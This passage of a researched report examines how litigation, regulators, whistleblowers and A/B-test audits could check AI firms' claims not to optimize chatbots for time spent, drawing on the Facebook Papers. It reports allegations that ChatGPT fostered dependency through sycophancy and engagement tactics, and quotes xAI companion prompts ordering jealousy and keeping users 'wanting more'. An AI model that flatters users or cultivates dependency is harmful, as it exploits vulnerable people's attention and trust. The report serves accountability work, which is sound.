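Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco. In its answer, OpenAI called his death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

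The case then slowed down. On February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy joined it with 11 similar suits (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). He paused all 12 until a trial judge took over and barred motions about discovery in the meantime, though the parties still had to negotiate over any requests already in dispute. OpenAI had supported joining the cases, and the Raine family had opposed it. Joining them does let lawyers make one set of requests and question each executive once. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee, MLex (2026) reported. The coordinated group had grown to 33 suits by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Swift (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps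 path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

None of this appears to have made public an OpenAI goal document, launch review or reward specification. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI fostered dependency through ChatGPT's memory, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, likewise alleges that the memory feature draws people "further and further into engagement". These are inferences from how the product behaves, and they have the same weakness as a behavioural audit. Florida says that it has personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", a standard phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

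Much depends on whether the law treats ChatGPT as a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules on defective products. The families reply that the company made defective design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families could still pursue negligence claims, so discovery could continue. A federal case could move faster than the state ones. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

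In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in a suit against Character.AI, which opened the way to discovery. Megan Garcia had brought the case after her 14-year-old son died following months of conversations with the company's characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired the company's founders, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement prevented a trial that might have shown the public how Character.AI set its goals for time spent. Kentucky sued the company the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes that suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The records could still become public through that case.

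Dates will limit what any of these cases can show about OpenAI's public claims. Adam Raine died in April 2025, four months before OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent and nine months before it promised not to optimize for time spent. If his family's lawyers found a 2024 document that set a goal for minutes of use, it would be important evidence in their case, but it would not make the later promise false. Suits about more recent events could show more about whether OpenAI kept that promise. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes one by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. The family's lawyers have good grounds to request records from the months when the promise was in force.

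### The New York Times case

Copyright litigation has given outsiders their best view so far of OpenAI's internal records. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of training models on their articles without permission, and OpenAI says this is fair use. The parties in the combined copyright cases have answered thousands of written requests and produced more than a million documents, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows such cases.

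In September 2026 the court unsealed a memorandum in which the publishers quoted internal messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive" (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*). Brent Hecht, a Microsoft scientist, had described the alleged copying as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". The publishers argue that the messages show the companies knew their products would compete with journalism.

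The messages don't directly concern time spent, but they suggest that senior staff put candid views about the product in writing. Turley's files would be an obvious target for document requests in a case about engagement. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has brought out even more personal writing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge cited a private 2017 note by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman in refusing to dismiss Musk's fraud allegations. OpenAI has accused Musk of taking such notes out of context.

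According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers asked the judge in July 2026 to punish OpenAI for obstructing the search. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to look for their articles in its training data and in ChatGPT's answers. These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI has resisted keeping and sharing logs partly because they contain users' private conversations. A magistrate judge nevertheless ordered it in late 2025 to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A sample of that size would be very useful for measuring how often ChatGPT tries to prolong conversations, but the publishers may use it only for their copyright claims.

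If the allegation about search tools is true, it would matter for every other case against OpenAI, because a search that finds nothing is reliable only if the company has accurately described what it can search. Someone testing a claim about time spent should therefore start with the data systems. Before accepting that OpenAI can't compare weekly minutes across versions of ChatGPT, a lawyer could depose an engineer who runs its usage dashboards.

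Other records may be deleted before anyone can request them. In a separate case, OpenAI (2026) has accused Musk and his companies of using self-deleting messages to avoid preserving evidence. This is also an allegation by an opponent, but such messages would be a particular problem for anyone trying to find out which usage goals xAI set for Grok.

### When a false claim is illegal

Regulators can demand documents without first suing. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their chatbots. It asked, among other things, how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. Anthropic and Microsoft did not receive orders, so the inquiry will not test their denials.

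The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, and it keeps companies' trade secrets confidential. It may eventually publish a report, but perhaps not soon. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its findings until September 2024. Many of those findings described the companies as a group.

The FTC can also bring cases over deceptive claims. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent to mislead. If time was an effective target, OpenAI's sentence about time spent could therefore be deceptive even if everyone who approved it was sincere. The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so an investigator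 could ask OpenAI what evidence it had on January 16, 2026.

The law makes an exception for puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that reasonable people don't rely on it. "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" is hard to defend as puffery because it states a fact about the company's conduct. OpenAI would find it easier to defend its promise to give the answer that is "most helpful to you". Anthropic could make a similar defence of "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer", or argue that in context the sentence is only about advertisers. But its promise to keep Claude free of ads is as definite as OpenAI's statement about time spent, and much easier to check. Microsoft's denial of "optimizing for screen time" is harder to defend as puffery than its denial of "chasing engagement", which is a looser phrase.

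State attorneys general, who enforce similar laws, have made the most direct official request for engagement records that is publicly known. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. It covered advertising, internal policies and "user engagement and retention", a source told Reuters (*OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, Miami Herald). Tom's Hardware reported that the coalition included 42 states and that the subpoena also covered sycophancy. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively", took the states' concerns seriously and already had measures to protect users, according to Fortune (2026).

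In October eight states filed their own suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to increase engagement and build dependency. Since engagement is supporting evidence and not the main charge, OpenAI may argue that requests for years of usage experiments are too broad. A state would have a stronger case for getting those records if it also challenged the sentence about time spent as deceptive.

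The European Commission has wider powers over companies in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which ChatGPT's search function joined in August 2026. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and require staff to explain the company's algorithms and data handling. It can fine a company up to 1% of annual turnover for giving misleading information or refusing an inspection. Inspectors can't enter an office in San Francisco uninvited, so they would probably rely on OpenAI's Dublin office and on demands for data. The Commission doesn't have these powers over Claude, which is not in that tier.

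When the Commission uses these powers, outsiders mostly learn its conclusions. In February 2026, after studying TikTok's internal data and documents, it announced a preliminary finding that the company's addictive design broke the Act. The announcement gave the Commission's reasons, but the public could not read those records.

### How far to trust what comes out

Lawyers choose which documents the public sees, and they choose ones that help them win. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint in the Raine suit included "selective portions" of Adam Raine's chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so people outside the case could not check this objection at the time. OpenAI later reported that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

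Selection matters most with casual messages. If one message in 20,000 at a well-run company contains a crass remark about keeping users hooked, a million messages will contain about 50 such remarks, enough for a lawyer to spend an afternoon presenting them in court. In Los Angeles, Lanier showed the jury that someone at Meta considered the algorithm "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". That person may have been right or just venting.

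Selective quotation is less of a problem with formal records, because a company writes a limited number of them and a court can order it to produce all of those from a given period. If a plaintiff obtained every ChatGPT launch review from 2026 and found that staff had listed longer use as a benefit in 30 out of 40, OpenAI could not easily blame selective quotation. If none of the reviews listed it, the complete set would be good evidence for OpenAI, which could release it voluntarily.

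Settlements often keep such records from the public, but they can also require their release. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry made the companies open their internal documents to the public, and historians and health researchers still use them. The states suing OpenAI could seek the same terms for goal documents and launch reviews. OpenAI would probably object that these contain trade secrets, but if the cases last until 2029, a product goal from early 2026 will be of little use to a competitor.

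## Whistleblowers and leaked research

An employee who copies documents can show the public in months what a court might take years to release. The fullest example is the large collection of internal papers that Frances Haugen, a product manager, took when she left Facebook in 2021. The papers describe the score that Facebook used to rank posts and, unlike the code that Twitter published two years later, record staff arguing over what the score was doing and whether to change it.

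### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour posts that got friends and family interacting. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected that "the time people spend on Facebook and some measures of engagement will go down".

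*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on the papers, says the company had a less public motive, which was to reverse a decline in user activity. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually stop coming.

Facebook ranked posts to maximize a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, and judged its own success by the total. Each kind of interaction earned a set number of points. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or message was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook had some evidence for these choices. It surveyed more than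 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than how.

The formula scored comments the same way whether they came from a good conversation or a quarrel. Before any multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes got 100 points. A post about immigration with 10 likes, 6 angry reactions and 4 long comments got 160 (10 for the likes, 30 for the reactions and 120 for the comments), even if all the comments were insults.

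Facebook's researchers soon noticed the effects of the change. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. A 2019 report found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

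The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people were spending less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

### The fixes that Facebook refused

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces the weight of the "angry" reaction through the papers and shows that it took three years to reach zero.

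| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Love and sad reactions, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes", when it actually weighted them five times as much. This is the clearest example in the papers of a misleading public statement about a weight, and nobody outside the company could have corrected it by looking at their own feed.

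By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation. Staff proposed giving these reactions less weight in ranking posts, but the company dropped a plan to do so worldwide at the last minute. When Facebook finally set the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. The company had tolerated the harm for years to protect engagement, which this evidence suggests was never at risk.

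The angry reaction was only a small part of the total score, but it did harm because it was concentrated on the worst posts. People clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At four points each, angry reactions supplied under 2% of the points from those three sources.

Reshares mattered more. Part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if Facebook predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of strangers. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced this boost for posts about health and civic matters. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. In a memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing it but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

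That sentence is the best evidence in the papers of what Facebook was optimizing for, because it gives the condition for a launch. It is Stepanov's summary rather than a transcript, but she wrote it for colleagues who would act on it, so she had good reason to get it right.

### Facebook's reply

The Wall Street Journal began publishing its articles in September 2021, and Haugen testified to the Senate on October 5. Facebook objected mainly to the motives attributed to it. Clegg (2021), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the series relied on "cherry-picking selective quotes". He called it "just plain false" that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. He wrote that the company turned down some proposals because their drawbacks outweighed their benefits, and that this did not mean it had stopped looking for improvements. Connecticut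 Public (2021) reported that another executive, Neil Potts, said he "would categorically deny" that Facebook profits from promoting inflammatory content.

Zuckerberg's note to staff, *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, contains the strongest argument in Facebook's defence. He pointed out that Facebook had adopted the MSI change knowing that people would spend less time on the site, and asked whether a company focused on profits over people would do that. He added that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry posts.

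Clegg is right that a rejected proposal proves little by itself, and the papers contain opinions as well as findings. A 2018 presentation answered the question "Is Ranking Good?" with "Probably", then argued that ranked feeds encourage weaker friendships. Other employees disagreed in the comments, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. But Clegg's post does not dispute the point values or the Stepanov memo.

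The papers show that from 2018 to 2020 Facebook optimized its feed for a weighted count of interactions. The count affected how posts were ranked and influenced at least one important launch decision. Haugen said it also affected employees' bonuses (ABC News, 2021), which would make it a staff goal as well. Zuckerberg's statement about time spent was true, but users could learn little from it about the target. Facebook accepted some loss of time spent to get more comments and more daily users. An AI company could make the same trade and truthfully deny that it optimizes for time spent.

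The papers don't show that anyone at Facebook set out to make people angry. Anger began as a side effect, though after 2019 the company could no longer call it unexpected. The papers also don't establish that the feed divided whole societies. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, noted that some partisan divisions in the US had been growing since long before the company existed.

### How to weigh an insider's account

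Checking a whistleblower's account starts with what the person saw. Haugen joined Facebook in 2019, so she couldn't have watched the company choose the 2018 ranking weights, and her account of the reasons is only as good as the documents behind it. She was well qualified to read them. She told the Senate in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) that she had worked mostly on ranking and recommendation products at four large technology companies.

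Internal documents are stronger evidence than a whistleblower's memory, especially formal ones such as a launch memo or a table of weights, which have to be accurate enough for colleagues to use.

Several sources are better than one only if they learned the fact separately. Suppose two people each have a one in five chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is one in 25 if they learned it independently, but still one in five if both heard it from the same colleague. Newspapers often report that "two people" confirmed something without explaining how each of them knew.

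People who stand to gain from a claim may still be right, though their interest is a reason to check it. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that its new ranking rewarded divisive posts. BuzzFeed was losing traffic at the time, so he had an obvious interest in getting the ranking changed. Facebook's data scientists, who had no such interest, came to much the same conclusion.

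The last step is to compare the company's response with the specific allegation. A precise denial, such as "no team had a goal for daily users in 2025", puts the company at risk if a document later contradicts it. A statement that the company cares about its users does not address the allegation. Silence means little, since companies ignore reporters' questions for many reasons.

### Former OpenAI staff

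Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the week it began testing ads in ChatGPT. She had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. In a New York Times essay explaining her resignation, she wrote that she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones wouldn't, because advertising gives the company strong incentives to override its own rules.

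One sentence in the essay seems to bear directly on the optimization target. Hitzig writes that "it has been reported" that OpenAI already optimizes for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. She is citing the press rather than her own observations, so her essay adds no new source for the claim. She may have been referring to published employee accounts of ChatGPT's April 2025 update or of an internal memo declaring a "Code Orange". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* dropped the qualification and stated as fact that OpenAI was already optimizing for engagement. A reader of both articles might mistake them for two firsthand accounts.

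Hitzig may have been better placed to report how staff understood the ads principles. She describes a rule against optimizing engagement "solely to generate more advertising revenue". That is much narrower than OpenAI's public statement about time spent, because it would let the company pursue engagement for other reasons, such as selling subscriptions. The wording may just be her paraphrase, but an investigator should ask for the internal version.

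In an October 2025 essay, Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, called on the company to prove that it had "mitigated" serious mental health problems among ChatGPT users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made that claim when announcing that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. The essay, reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, also urged OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. Adler objected that OpenAI's estimates of psychosis and suicidal thinking among its users came "without comparison to rates from the past few months", in the original wording quoted by Deepfake Watch. Three former regulators also criticized the estimates.

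Adler knows some of this history firsthand. In 2021 he dealt with a role-playing game built on OpenAI's models, and one analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations in it were sexually explicit. He left the company in late 2024 (Fortune, 2025), so he can't testify to what it optimized for in 2025. But his argument that a single figure can't show that a problem has shrunk doesn't depend on inside knowledge.

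### Accounts from inside xAI

The press accounts of xAI come closer to direct evidence of a usage target. The Washington Post attributed the claim that Musk promoted "user active seconds" to two unnamed people, so readers can't judge how they knew or whether they learned it separately. However, Fortune reported that Musk publicized a similar figure for X, "user seconds," in January 2024, and he could easily have asked for the same measure at xAI.

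Siddiqui and fellow reporters also obtained a waiver that asked staff who shape Grok's answers to agree to work with sexual and other disturbing material, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The source code for Grok's website instructed a companion called Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another character's instructions called for a connection that leaves people "wanting more right now".

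These instructions add to the evidence that xAI wrote its companions to hold users' attention. To show that the metric also affected training or launches, an investigator would still need evidence such as a launch review that cited it.

### What a whistleblower may report

Suppose a data scientist at OpenAI read the launch reviews for 2026 and found that most listed longer use as a benefit. She would have good reason to think the company's claim about time spent was false. Whether the law would protect her if she reported it depends on where she works and whom she tells.

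| Law | Who can use it | Does it cover a false claim about time spent? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Probably, as a report of illegal deception |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly staff who handle severe safety risks | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including contractors | Probably, as a breach of consumer law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI company staff | Perhaps |
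| FTC Whistleblower Act (proposed) | Current and former employees | Yes, if the claim is deceptive |

SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, is the best-known law for AI whistleblowers, but it would not help an employee who revealed that a chatbot was optimized to keep people talking. It forbids large AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that kept ten million lonely people talking for an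 extra hour a day would not meet this definition. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the statute also excuses false statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 is fairly strong for the reports it covers. Its text, published by Counsel Stack (2025), requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update anyone who uses it on the investigation every month. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The law also bars AI developers from using contracts to stop "covered" employees from reporting ordinary legal violations. But a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety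 incidents, so a person who runs A/B tests on a chatbot probably isn't covered.

California's older law is more useful to her. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer is breaking the law, even if she turns out to be wrong, and who tells a government agency or someone with authority over the employee. Deceptive advertising is illegal under state and federal law, so she could go to the state's attorney general or the FTC. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that section 1102.5 leaves out contractors and that the state can fine an employer only $10,000 for each violation. That is 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large" under SB 53. An employee can also sue for damages, which a company may fear more than the fine.

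Section 1102.5 does not cover disclosures to newspapers. If the data scientist gave the launch reviews to a reporter, she would have to rely on other legal arguments.

### The EU's rules and reporting channel

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, including consumer protection. In some circumstances it also protects people who go public, for example if they have already reported the breach to the authorities and nothing has happened. LawAI notes that the directive's protection can extend to family members, which matters in an industry where couples often both work for AI companies.

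The AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of AI Act breaches. Since August 2026 the EU Whistleblower Directive has expressly protected people who report such breaches. A misleading blog post about whether a product is optimized for time spent would not in itself break the AI Act, so a report about it would more naturally go to a national consumer authority. But if OpenAI gave the AI Office confidential documentation that misstated what its model is designed to optimize for, an employee who knew this could report it through the channel. It is doubtful how much the directive could help an employee dismissed in San Francisco, where many of the people who know about launches work.

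### Proposals in Congress

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover the whole United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and by June 2026 it was still in its first committee, according to wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. If the separate bill has not passed when the new Congress takes over in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

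The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law forbids it. This threshold is much lower than SB 53's. Evidence that a chatbot was making vulnerable users dependent might meet it, but evidence that a company misdescribed a metric would do so only with evidence of harm. The bill also covers violations of law, and a deceptive claim could count as one. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a jury after 180 days, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

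The FTC Whistleblower Act, a bill introduced on October 9, 2026, fits misleading product claims much better. The FTC polices deceptive advertising but has no comprehensive programme to protect or reward whistleblowers. The bill would protect people who report violations of consumer protection law to the agency and give them incentives to come forward, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026). The bill would matter most to employees in states whose own laws are weaker than California's.

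Until a law like that passes, securities law may offer the best-tested route. *2021 Facebook leak*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, recounts that the group Whistleblower Aid filed eight complaints with the SEC for Haugen, alleging securities fraud. An Anthropic employee could file a similar complaint if she believed that the company's registration statement misled investors about how its managers use a metric.

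### Contracts, shares and dismissal

Legal protection is of limited use to people who could lose a lot of money by speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The same year, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements required staff to seek approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

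Even without those clauses, a fired employee normally loses any unvested shares. She may also be unsure whether her evidence is legally protected. Reward weights and test results are usually trade secrets, and they become evidence of wrongdoing only if a regulator accepts a reading of the company's public claim that makes it false. Vague denials are therefore harder to disprove and riskier for the company's own staff to challenge.

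Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to her former coworkers.

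### Research that stops after a leak

In a 2021 note to staff, Zuckerberg warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects sends the message that "it's safer not to look at all". Critics of Facebook should take that warning seriously. He also promised that Facebook would keep studying its effects.

Former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that after Haugen's disclosures, the company's lawyers had begun to screen and restrict sensitive research, including studies of children using virtual reality. Meta replied that the allegations relied on documents selected to create a false narrative. Leaks may not be the only reason for the restrictions, since Haugen herself had complained that employees were silenced for asking the "wrong" questions, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of her testimony.

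If an AI company has no research on whether its launches make people more dependent on its chatbot, an investigator should ask whether anyone proposed a study and, if so, who turned it down. The lack of research isn't evidence that the launches had no such effect.

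## Auditing A/B tests and launch decisions

The public knows what condition Mark Zuckerberg set for one Facebook launch in 2020 because Anna Stepanov put it in a memo and Frances Haugen copied the memo. An auditor with access to a company's A/B tests would not have to depend on a leaked memo. Companies that test most changes before releasing them keep a record of each test, and a few hundred of these records can reveal which metrics determine launch decisions, even if nobody wrote the rule down.

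### What an experimentation platform stores

Large software companies run their A/B tests on an experimentation platform, a system that assigns users to versions, logs what they do and calculates the results. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Experimentation Platform* (Gupta, Ulanova and colleagues, 2018) describes Microsoft's platform. *Engineering for a Science-Centric Experimentation Platform* (2019) lists its four main parts: a portal where staff set up tests, a service that runs them, a service that processes the logs, and a component that analyses the results.

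The travel site Booking.com has published an unusually full account of the records it keeps on its A/B tests. *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (Lopez Kaufman, Pitchforth and Vermeer, 2017) reports that staff ran more than a thousand tests at a time and could search an archive going back to the first one. For each test, the archive holds the hypothesis, every iteration, the data exactly as the test's owners saw them, and the final decision. Staff also have to say beforehand which metrics they expect to change and how, which makes it harder to choose a flattering metric afterwards.

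| Record | What it contains | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | What staff expected to change, and why | The aim, before anyone knew the result |
| Primary metrics | The measures staff hoped to improve | The intended target |
| Guardrail metrics | Measures that must not get worse | What the company refuses to give up |
| Assignment logs | Which users got which version, and when | Whether any tests are missing from the archive |
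| Results | The change in each metric, with a margin of error | Where metrics conflicted |
| Reviewers' comments | Objections and requests for more data | Reasons that the numbers leave out |
| Decision | The version released, the date and the decider | The effective target, over many tests |

Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* describes the company's default rule for releasing a change. Staff should release it only if it clearly improves at least one success metric, is no more than a set margin worse than the old version on any guardrail metric, and shows no other sign of harm or of a faulty test.

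A guardrail on time spent can raise it even if no team is trying to. Suppose a third of a company's updates cut time spent by 1%, a third leave it unchanged and a third raise it by 1%. If a guardrail blocks the updates that cut it, the rest raise it by 0.5% on average, or about 10% after 20 launches. Zuckerberg's condition in the Stepanov memo was a similar guardrail for Facebook's interaction score. An auditor therefore needs to check both a company's guardrails and its goals for time spent.

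### OpenAI's purchase of Statsig

OpenAI owns the technology behind Statsig, a well-known experimentation platform that many companies used for A/B tests. It announced the acquisition on September 2, 2025. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, became OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications, in charge of product engineering for ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) that the platform had "already played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly". In a testimonial published by Statsig, an OpenAI data engineering manager credited the platform with helping OpenAI scale to "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users".

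OpenAI's purchase of Statsig still needed regulatory approval when OpenAI announced it, but it later went through. MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* gives the price as $1.1 billion. In May 2026 the analytics company Amplitude took over Statsig's brand and outside customers. Amplitude's chief executive, Spenser Skates, referred to "the Statsig team at OpenAI" in *Amplitude and Statsig Partnership*. He told investors that OpenAI would keep running the technology internally, according to MarketBeat's *Amplitude Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*.

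A company can use a testing platform to pursue any goal, so none of this is evidence that OpenAI optimizes for time spent. But it does make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it has no orderly records to audit. According to *Make a Decision*, part of Statsig's public manual, a test's results stop updating on the day staff make their decision but remain accessible. If staff release a version while keeping some users on the old one for comparison, the software adds an entry to a decision log and saves a read-only copy of the original results. OpenAI may have modified its copy of the software, so an auditor would have to check that it still has these features.

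### The audit in steps

The same procedure would work for ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot or Gemini.

1. Obtain the full register of experiments for the period of the claim. For OpenAI's promise about time spent, that means everything since January 16, 2026. The register should include tests without a launch, since Statsig's *Ending an Experiment* lists ways to abandon a test, reset it or put off the decision.
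2. Test whether the register is complete. Each change in the company's release notes should match a test, or an explanation of why there wasn't one. Each test that appears in the traffic logs should also appear in the register. If the auditor picks 60 releases at random and finds all 60, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% are missing.
3. Draw a random sample of tests and read the files. For some of them, recalculate the results from the raw logs.
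4. Find the tests in which metrics conflicted, such as those where return rate rose and task success (the share of users who get what they came for) fell.
5. Record which version the company released in each of these cases, and so which metric it put first.
6. Interview the people who made the decisions, separately and about particular launches. General questions about priorities will mostly get the official answer.

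An auditor learns most from launch decisions where metrics conflict. A good update helps people finish their tasks and also brings them back, so a company will release it whether it cares only about usefulness or only about return rate. Metrics do conflict in practice. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) mentions tests at the video app ShareChat that could lead to fewer but longer sessions, or to more views but fewer engagements.

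Booking.com's methods for catching its own errors would also help an auditor check its A/B test results. Two groups of engineers calculate the same common metrics separately, without reviewing each other's code, and investigate any differences. Staff also run A/A tests, in which both groups of users get the same version. At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of these tests should show a difference by chance, and a much higher share would suggest that the platform's statistics are wrong.

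### An invented example

Suppose an auditor draws 400 experiments at random from a chatbot company's register of several thousand. In 40 of them, the new version raised return rate but lowered task success, both by more than chance would easily explain. The company shipped the new version in 31 of those 40 (78%). The 95% confidence interval for the whole register is about 62% to 88%.

Without the requirement about chance, the auditor would count every measured rise and fall, however small, and about a quarter of tests with no real effect would look like this kind of conflict, assuming the two metrics vary independently. Requiring both changes to pass the usual significance threshold should reduce that to fewer than one in 400.

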